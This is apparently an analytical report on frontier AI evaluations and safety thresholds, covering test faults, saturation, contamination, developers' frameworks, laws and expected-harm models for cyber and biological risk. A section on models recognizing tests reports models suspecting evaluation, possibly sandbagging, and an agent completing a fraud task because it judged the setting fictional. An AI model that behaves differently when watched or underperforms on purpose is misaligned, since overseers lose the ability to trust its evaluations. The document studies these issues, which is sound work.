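Faults in the test caused some failures in the 2025 exercise. In one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts. The institutes read the records and found that an agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test machine in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. Many of the affected tasks could still be solved another way, so these figures don't show how much higher the scores should have been.

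Faults like these make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Fixing them raises scores, which can look like progress in the next model. A test method could require evaluators to show that each task is solvable on the machine they use, for example by having a person complete it or running a known solution first.

Graders can be too lenient or too strict. In another part of the exercise, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or sensitive information. People and two other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one model grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The model graders were usually more lenient than people, but stricter for Mandarin Chinese.

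How often a model grader disagrees with people does not show how far off its score is. Suppose people judge 40% of an agent's actions safe, and the grader disagrees with them on a quarter of the actions. If the grader is always more lenient, it will report 65%. If its errors fall equally in both directions, it will report 40%, the same as the human graders. A rule about model graders therefore has to limit their bias as well as their disagreement with people.

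Human graders also need clear rules. They disagreed, for example, about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without first removing the patient's name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test begins.

### Saturation

A saturated test can no longer show that a model lacks an ability. AISI uses two simulated networks to test whether models can carry out a long attack. Until spring 2026, an evaluator could treat a model's failure to finish them as evidence that it could not complete an attack of that length. McFadyen and colleagues note that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete both. It was the second version of the model that AISI had tested, so an update to one model can be enough to saturate a test.

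Finishing a simulated attack does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. But once a model has finished one, an evaluator who wants to argue that it could not break into such a company needs other evidence, such as results from a harder simulation or from a test with defenders who respond.

Token budgets can extend a test's useful life. Suppose two models complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, one with 90 million tokens and the other with 5 million (these numbers are invented). Their final scores are the same, but people with much less money could afford to carry out the attack with the second model. Scores at a low budget could still separate the models after scores at a high budget no longer do.

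Tests can also start out too hard. With success rates near 5% at small budgets, Cybench could reveal little about the difference between models E and F, and a weaker model would have scored about the same. A model may also appear safe because it lacks skill rather than because it is cautious. When Canada's institute tested the agents in Farsi, model B handled sensitive information safely more often than it did in English. The institute found that the model was worse at using the tools in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as it improved. Such a safety result can become outdated even if nobody changes the test or weakens the model's safeguards.

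### Contamination and NIST's blind tests

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have appeared in a model's training data. Suppose a model would normally get half of 200 questions right, but 60 of them were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right. Its expected score rises from 50% to 63.5%.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, this error is on the cautious side, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. But it also lets a developer dismiss a worrying score by blaming contamination, and without clean questions nobody can prove the developer wrong.

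One response is AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of tests on unseen data that NIST (2026) launched in July. Organizations supply data that nobody else has and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them in an isolated environment so that the questions cannot leak into future training data. NIST scores every model on a task with the same measure and publishes the results by name, with their uncertainty.

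AITE is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the tasks as controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), reviewing variants in the human genome, and recognizing public safety events in images. None of the three measures a dangerous capability. NIST wants to expand to hundreds of tasks and eventually to handle sensitive but unclassified government data, which would make the programme more suitable for testing dangerous capabilities. It has set no dates for this.

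When questions are kept secret, outside researchers cannot check them for mistakes like the wrong file name in Intercode. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when testing a company's private model, because the evaluator has to send the questions to the company's servers and trust the company not to keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in such tests.

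Neither approach stops a test from becoming too easy, because a model that is capable enough can answer every question without having seen any of them.

### Models that recognize a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warned that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

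Other measurements are lower but not directly comparable. Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where suspicion of a test affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic found such cases in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had reported Mythos Preview privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

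A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a direct problem for alignment tests, because they measure what the model chooses to do. If it behaves well only when it suspects a test, a good result reveals little about its behaviour elsewhere. The 96% figure shows only that the model considered that it might be in a test, not that it behaved better as a result. cheema's main complaint about Anthropic's report is similarly that it measures how often the model suspects a test but gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour.

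Capability tests are less affected when a model recognizes them, because recognizing a test doesn't enable a model to solve a task it is incapable of solving. Unless the model has memorized or looked up the answer, a success is still good evidence of ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have deliberately done worse than it could ("sandbagged"). AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). The AISI report is now about a year old, and models have since become more likely to suspect they are being tested.

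Models also suspect they are being tested during capability tests. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes research that translated models' internal states into words and found signs of unspoken suspicion in 26% of coding benchmarks, compared with less than 1% of normal use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In the 2025 joint exercise, one agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number. It complied, describing the task as an exercise with a fictional character. The institutes noticed at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to know its environment was simulated. The same agents might have refused if they had believed the consequences were real.

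Evaluators can check for an effect by comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only about 20 out of 500 would be free of suspicion. That is too few for a precise comparison, because a 50% success rate on 20 runs has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Evaluators would first need more realistic tasks, such as ones based on records of ordinary use. They can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks before testing it, which may make an ability harder to hide.

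### Which parts of a test method last

The parts of a method age at different rates. A rule about how to choose a budget can outlast many particular budgets, and the same is true of tasks and software:

| Part of the method | Rule that can last | Detail likely to expire |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Raise it until scores level off, and report the curve | 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | Match the threat, and report every attempt | Ten attempts per task |
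| Agent software | Name it, and try more than one harness | A particular version of Codex |
| Tasks | Keep some private, and check that each can be solved | The 79 tasks in Intercode |
| Difficulty | Compare with people and earlier models | "Only an expert could finish this network" |
| Test recognition | Report how often it occurs and how it was measured | A rate found for one model |

Some testing advice has lasted through several generations of models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, recommends comparing models with people or with other models, and using separate tasks for tuning and testing. It also lists ways to draw out a model's abilities, including improving prompts, changing settings, training the model further, getting around safeguards and building software around the model. None of this advice depends on a particular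 task or number, and the network's July 2026 guide still recommends separate questions for tuning and testing.

Lasting rules can take a lot of compute to follow. With 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, the maximum would be under 0.9 billion. A rule requiring evaluators to continue until scores level off also needs to define "level off", for instance as a gain of less than 2 points when the token budget doubles. Evaluators would have to check that a time or step limit had not caused the plateau, which McFadyen and colleagues warn can happen.

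When evaluators replace an expired task set, they can't compare new scores directly with old ones, because a score of 40% on the new tasks may represent more ability than 70% on the old ones. They can link the two sets by running both on the same models for a while. If the sets share some questions, the ability and difficulty estimates that Keller and colleagues used for NIST could put old and new scores on one scale. This works only while the shared questions stay out of training data and some models still get them wrong, so a standards body would have to prepare each new set before the old one is saturated.

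## The thresholds that developers and laws use

Most AI developers have chosen thresholds that describe in words what a dangerous model could do or how much harm it could cause. These thresholds do not name a test, so they still apply when a test becomes outdated. California law and the EU's code of practice call for thresholds but let each company choose its own.

### Cyber and biological thresholds

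Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could rely on the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

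OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes how OpenAI defines these levels for biological threats. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

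OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

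Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" that depend partly on harm. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the cyber level if it helped enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The biological level had similar wording and covered help given to people with low to medium resources. Version 3.1 added a lower "tracked" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not for cyber.

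| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | None in its voluntary policy | Two capability levels | One level, based on added harm |
| Biological threshold | Two capability levels | Two capability levels | A critical level based on added harm, and a lower tracked level |
| Test named in the threshold | None | None | None |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with an internal safety group | An internal process whose final authority is unclear |

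None of the three developers gives a number for how well safeguards must work. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind asks that the remaining risk be "acceptable".

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High cyber level without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that follows. For example, a model might automate attacks on company networks but also help the companies fix their security flaws just as quickly. Its capability would be high, but the expected harm might barely change.

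### Baselines for measuring extra help

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" imply a comparison, and the three companies use different baselines. OpenAI's High biological level measures help relative to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI.

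Suppose that 5% of teams complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 15% with the best AI models of 2023, and 25% with a new model. (These numbers are invented.) The new model adds 20 percentage points under OpenAI's baseline, the 2021 tools, but only 10 under Anthropic's, the 2023 models. Two companies could therefore run the same study on the same model and disagree about whether the model helped significantly.

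All three baselines have the advantage of staying fixed. If each new model were compared only with last year's, a series of 10-point gains might never look significant, even after the success rate had risen from 5% to 55%. But studies that use these baselines are harder to run, because the control group has to work without tools that most people now use every day.

### How a company decides that a model has crossed

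At Anthropic, staff assess the risks and write a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being similarly risky.

OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives.

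OpenAI had to apply its Critical cyber level in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and the views of experts. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The announcement did not give scores or name the tests.

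OpenAI acted before it was sure, so in effect it used guarded acceptance, with judgement in place of a calculated margin. Anthropic had done something similar in 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company prepared stronger protections because it expected that future models might meet its threshold. Acting early is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but outsiders could not tell how close Astra was to the threshold, or whether another company would have drawn the same conclusion from the same results.

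Google DeepMind builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. These thresholds can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. If a model reaches one but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has become too easy, but it also lets the company postpone an expensive decision.

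Google DeepMind may also consider what other public models can do. If similar models are already available with few protections, it reasons, releasing another probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but the standard can fall if every company follows it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

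### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used numbers instead. Its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025 required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK. This benchmark tests whether a model, under pressure, contradicts answers it gives in other circumstances.

Neither limit is a capability threshold. The first is a safeguard threshold, and how much it protects depends on how consistently the model refuses the same query. A model that has a 4% chance of answering any restricted query, independently on each attempt, is within the limit, but someone who asks 20 times has about a 56% chance of getting an answer. If the model instead always answers the same 4% of queries and refuses the rest, asking again makes no difference. The MASK limit is very loose, since a model could be dishonest in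 49% of cases and still meet it.

Numeric thresholds also have little effect if nothing happens when a model misses them. METR quotes xAI as saying it "may utilize" its thresholds. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute called them "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a release decision. It also listed xAI among the companies that had published and updated their frameworks, so the 2025 figures may no longer be current.

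### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic's policy used to be more specific about testing. The 2023 version relied on evaluations chosen in advance, with set amounts of computing for drawing out a model's capabilities and a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped these rules in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also thought the science was not good enough to justify a precise buffer.

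One clear benefit of specific rules was that Anthropic could tell when it had broken them. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the failures it found in the policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. A breach is much harder to identify under the replacement rule, which is to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. However, Anthropic also found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests, so it extended the interval to six months.

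Version 3.0, in February 2026, made the largest change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that commitment and turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

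*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. The new policy instead requires a public risk report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. This makes it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission now has fewer consequences.

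Version 3.0 also dropped cyber operations. The previous version had said they could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Williams and Freund note that cyber had never been a formal category and that Anthropic gave no reason for removing it. They suggest the company may have decided cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published the same month, acknowledged that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

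Anthropic still deals with cyber risks. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's requirements, sorts models into tiers for several risks, including cyber offence. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic also restricted access to its Mythos system, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. It did this without a cyber threshold in its voluntary policy, so outsiders could not use that policy to predict the restriction or to work out what would lead to another.

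The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the conditions for a pause had never been clear, because Anthropic's leaders could always change the policy if they did not want to pause.

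Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. Anthropic had kept its existing protections, and they thought it was better for the company to be honest about constraints than to maintain a promise it would not follow. They still objected that Anthropic largely judges its own progress.

Only some revisions have narrowed a policy. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and reduced its capability levels to High and Critical, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation that year, and the company added its tracked levels in 2026.

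### How common each element is

METR's comparison from December 2025 counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
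| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during evaluations | 7 |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA are the three companies without capability thresholds. Elicitation is the least common element, even though a developer that does little of it can easily stay below a threshold. The table shows whether a policy contains an element, not how strong the commitment is. It also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the current numbers may differ.

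Stelling and colleagues scored the same number of frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its framework used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

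Low scores partly result from comparing a young industry with much older ones, and a framework may not reflect what a company does in practice. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the median company could do much better without inventing anything. Some vagueness is deliberate. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while understanding of AI risk is still developing.

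### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these voluntary practices compulsory. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not specify the thresholds or the tests.

A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may give companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a limit of 1 in 20 than that it misjudged "significant help".

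The law also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) notes. If a standards body agreed on a method for testing hacking ability, developers would have to address it in their frameworks even if the law did not change.

According to Anterola and colleagues, the definition of catastrophic risk in both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act covers risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They say both laws require companies to mitigate such risks. The definition sets a severity but no numerical probability, so it is only half of a risk threshold. It gives a company no basis for treating a one-in-ten chance of 60 deaths differently from a one-in-a-million chance.

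The legal definition also covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which concerns existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. This may help explain why cyber offence appears only in the company's compliance framework, since a cyberattack could cause $1 billion in damage without destabilizing the world. OpenAI also has two documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

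The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter about the form a threshold must take. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign the code must define risk tiers for each systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm to society). The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though companies may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached, so that the company has a threshold in place before it needs one.

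METR's example framework, which draws mainly on the code, includes a measurable cyber tier. A model reaches it if, after proper elicitation, it can solve with 50% reliability hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the code does not prescribe this tier. It is much more precise than "significant help", but it does not specify which challenges to use or how large a computing budget to allow.

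In METR's example, the company compares its results with the tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. The margin works like a guard band, so a company might prepare its safeguards once a model reaches 50% reliability on four-hour challenges instead of waiting for eight-hour ones. The code requires evaluations to meet standards of validity and reproducibility, but the company still decides where to set the tiers and how much risk to accept.

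Governments can also intervene without relying on a company's thresholds, so a company that complies with its own framework may still have to withdraw a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of the model's public release. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security.

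## Deriving a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues use "harmonization" to mean a minimum threshold that applies to every company and a shared procedure for measuring it. This would standardize both the test and the required result, though companies could still set stricter thresholds. They tried to derive common thresholds for the three risks that the largest developers track. They propose a trigger based on one test for cyberattacks and a limit on the rate of progress for automated AI research, but they could not justify a threshold for biological weapons.

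### Expected harm

The common unit for cyber and biological risks is expected harm. For each type of attack, or pathway, the formula is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when one does. To isolate the effect of AI, the calculation subtracts the harm that would occur without it, then adds up the differences across all pathways. A final multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model. Public access through an online interface counts as 1. Publishing the model's weights counts as 2, because anyone could then copy the model, retrain it and remove its protections.

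Phishing for passwords is the pathway where AI adds the most harm. The model's baseline without AI is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. Public access to an AI model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts (16 million), and 12% of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

The approach combines two earlier proposals. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds. A 2025 methodology by Murray and colleagues has six steps: define the scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the harm without AI, choose test results that indicate risk, estimate what AI adds, and combine the estimates. Murray and colleagues also call for running ranges of values through a simulation, but Anterola and colleagues left this for later and used single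 values, so their totals have no calculated margin of error.

### The cyber calculation

The ten cyber pathways fall into five groups according to the attacker's skill. These are the results for a model like Mythos Preview. "Vetted access" means only approved users can use the model, and exposure is the multiplier for that kind of release.

| Type of attack | Added harm per year, public access | Exposure with vetted access | Added harm per year, vetted access |
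|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $26.4 billion | 0.1% | $0.03 billion |
| Business fraud and ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion | 0.5% | $0.12 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion | 0.9% | $0.16 billion |
| Attacks using unknown flaws or suppliers | $0.24 billion | 4.5% | $0.01 billion |
| Attacks on national infrastructure | $0.01 billion | 9% | Under $0.01 billion |
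| Total | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. The total for public access is far above that figure, and the total for vetted access is below it. For public access to meet the benchmark, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its original level. However, the legal figure applies to a single incident, while the totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. The researchers acknowledge this and treat $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

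Few of the inputs come from outside evidence:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm without AI | $500 billion a year | Published estimate, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Success rate against large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack |
| Split of the total among pathways | $80 billion for phishing, for example | Authors' assumption, chosen to add up to $500 billion |
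| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the pathway | Authors' assumption |
| Success rates for other attacks | 12% for phishing, for example | Authors' assumption |
| Exposure for each kind of release | 0.9% for large-company attacks with vetted access, for example | Authors' assumption |

Even the 60% success rate comes from a simulation, not from attacks on real companies. The paper also estimates the rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, which gives only 8.4%. It leaves the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using 8.4% would cut the estimated added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

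The conclusion about public access holds even under large changes to the assumptions. If cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm is still $13.6 billion. The calculation leaves out the use of AI for defence, which could offset much of the phishing and simple fraud. But even if defensive use cancelled all the added harm in the first two rows, about $18 billion would remain.

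The conclusion about vetted access is much weaker. Changing only the exposure for attacks on large companies from 0.9% to 5% raises the total from $0.32 billion to $1.05 billion, above the benchmark. The true exposure depends on how often criminals get past identity checks, take over approved accounts or steal the model. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements of this and describe their figures as targets for an audit.

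The calculation also lowers the estimate of added harm by applying the higher success rates only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible, as if existing attackers would not use AI. If existing attackers in the first three groups reached the same success rates, the added harm with public access would rise by $96.5 billion, to about $164 billion.

### The proposed cyber trigger

The proposed trigger is much simpler than the harm calculation. A model needs stronger safeguards if its rate of completing The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. Evaluators would have to fix the agent software and the number of attempts in advance, and allow 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had finished the simulation, but two released in April 2026 have. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10, and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Anterola and colleagues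 argue that a change from never finishing to sometimes finishing is easier to defend as a trigger than a specific rate such as 5%.

They say the trigger would stand even if the harm estimates changed. It needs some other justification, because the estimates don't support putting it there. They estimate that public access to a model that never finishes the simulation would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all of it from less skilled crime, so the added harm is far above $1 billion on both sides of the trigger. This is the most serious objection to the cyber case, since expected-harm modelling was meant to help decide where a capability threshold belongs. The calculation is more useful for comparing kinds of release and identifying which safeguards need auditing.

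The decision rule also lets a single lucky run decide the result, although it appears to prevent this. The trigger applies when the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, which is true after any success. With one completion in ten attempts, for example, the 95% interval starts at about 0.25%.

The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts, which the proposal does not specify. A model with a true completion rate of 5% has a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60, so a developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would choose 10.

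A shared trigger would still have made companies' decisions more predictable. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold but restricted access to Mythos Preview, which finished the simulation more often than GPT-5.5. The proposed trigger would have applied to both models.

Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels, for models that can discover software flaws by themselves and for models that can break into well-defended systems without help. To test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best model succeeded on it about 20% of the time. They do not say what score a model would need to qualify for the level. As more models finish The Last Ones, these higher levels will matter more than the first one.

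### Missing evidence on biological risk

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars. The chance of success, P, is the product of the chances of completing each of six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the biological agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and avoiding detection. If an attacker has several ways to complete a stage, the chance of completing it is higher than the chance that any one of them works. Two independent ways that each work 10% of the time give a combined chance of 19%.

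Because of this structure, a high score on a knowledge test may be a poor measure of the overall risk. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of completing everything else, for an overall chance of 0.8%. A perfect plan would raise the overall chance only to 1%. Practical help that doubled the chance of completing everything else would raise it to 1.6%.

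Most existing tests measure planning and knowledge. Models have saturated one set of long-form questions about biological threats. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. A 2024 study by the research organization RAND, however, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with language models and those made with only the internet. That study is old, but it shows why scores on knowledge tests cannot simply be used to measure the chance of a successful attack.

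Anthropic's expert uplift trials come closer to measuring the whole process. Participants' protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's preset warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not report confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise. Other organizations also cannot repeat the trials.

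The underlying difficulty is that sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N, P and h are all hypothetical. Researchers can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime when better crime data appear, but there is no comparable record of biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues therefore list what a threshold would need:

- a test that covers the whole process, is not saturated and has been validated by more than one organization
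- estimates of how much AI helps at each stage, especially with acquiring materials, preparing the agent and delivering it
- a common method for getting those estimates from experts in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence

With this evidence, a future trigger might apply when simulations show that AI could double the chance of success and the help comes at the practical stages rather than in planning. Until then, putting a number on the risk would make the experts' guesses look like measurements. The practical barriers may also weaken as laboratories automate more, so a threshold that relied on them would need regular review.

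Standards bodies could make progress on biology without estimating expected harm. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) suggests that they agree on "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. A committee could define and test for one such skill long before anyone can estimate the probability of an attack. It would still have to decide which combination of skills should trigger safeguards. That decision is difficult because models can far exceed experts on one skill, as the virology scores show, while their effect on a complete attack remains uncertain.

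### A limit on the rate of progress

Automated AI research could speed up AI's own development, which would bring other dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Because this risk involves no attempts or attackers to count, Anterola and colleagues set a limit on how fast models improve.

The largest developers already refer to speed in their thresholds for this risk. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. OpenAI's is progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". Google DeepMind refers to substantial acceleration without giving a number. If the doubling lasts a year and "several months" means three, the two numerical thresholds both represent 12 months of extra progress. Doubling the rate for a year gives 24 months' progress in 12, and five times the rate for three months gives 15 months' progress in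 three.

The proposed common threshold is five times the earlier rate for at least three months. To measure it, an evaluator would use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The evaluator first fits a line to a company's past scores to find the baseline rate, r₀, in points per year. The rate for a new model is

r = (new score − earlier score) / (time between the two releases)

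and the model crosses the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5 and the releases are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the evaluator compares the new one with an earlier predecessor. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If it moved forward every year, steady acceleration would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach 5.

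Mythos Preview provides a test case. It scored about 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 134 days earlier, had scored about 145, so the rate of increase was 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from two older Claude models, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.7, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

The rule has a large gap. A company whose models improved at four times the baseline rate for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times the amount implied by Anthropic's threshold, without ever reaching a ratio of 5. A rule that counted extra progress directly would close this gap, for example by setting the trigger at 12 extra months within any one-year period. Mythos Preview had gained about seven extra months in its 134 days.

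Companies can also lower the measured rate by waiting longer to release a model. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside auditors may need to measure models before release. They also note that the rule is backward-looking, because the newest model could not have contributed to the progress that produced it. They accept this because they want a minimum standard that every company should be willing to adopt. But a threshold based on what companies have already accepted may not be low enough to keep the risk acceptable.

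### METR's assessment of Anthropic

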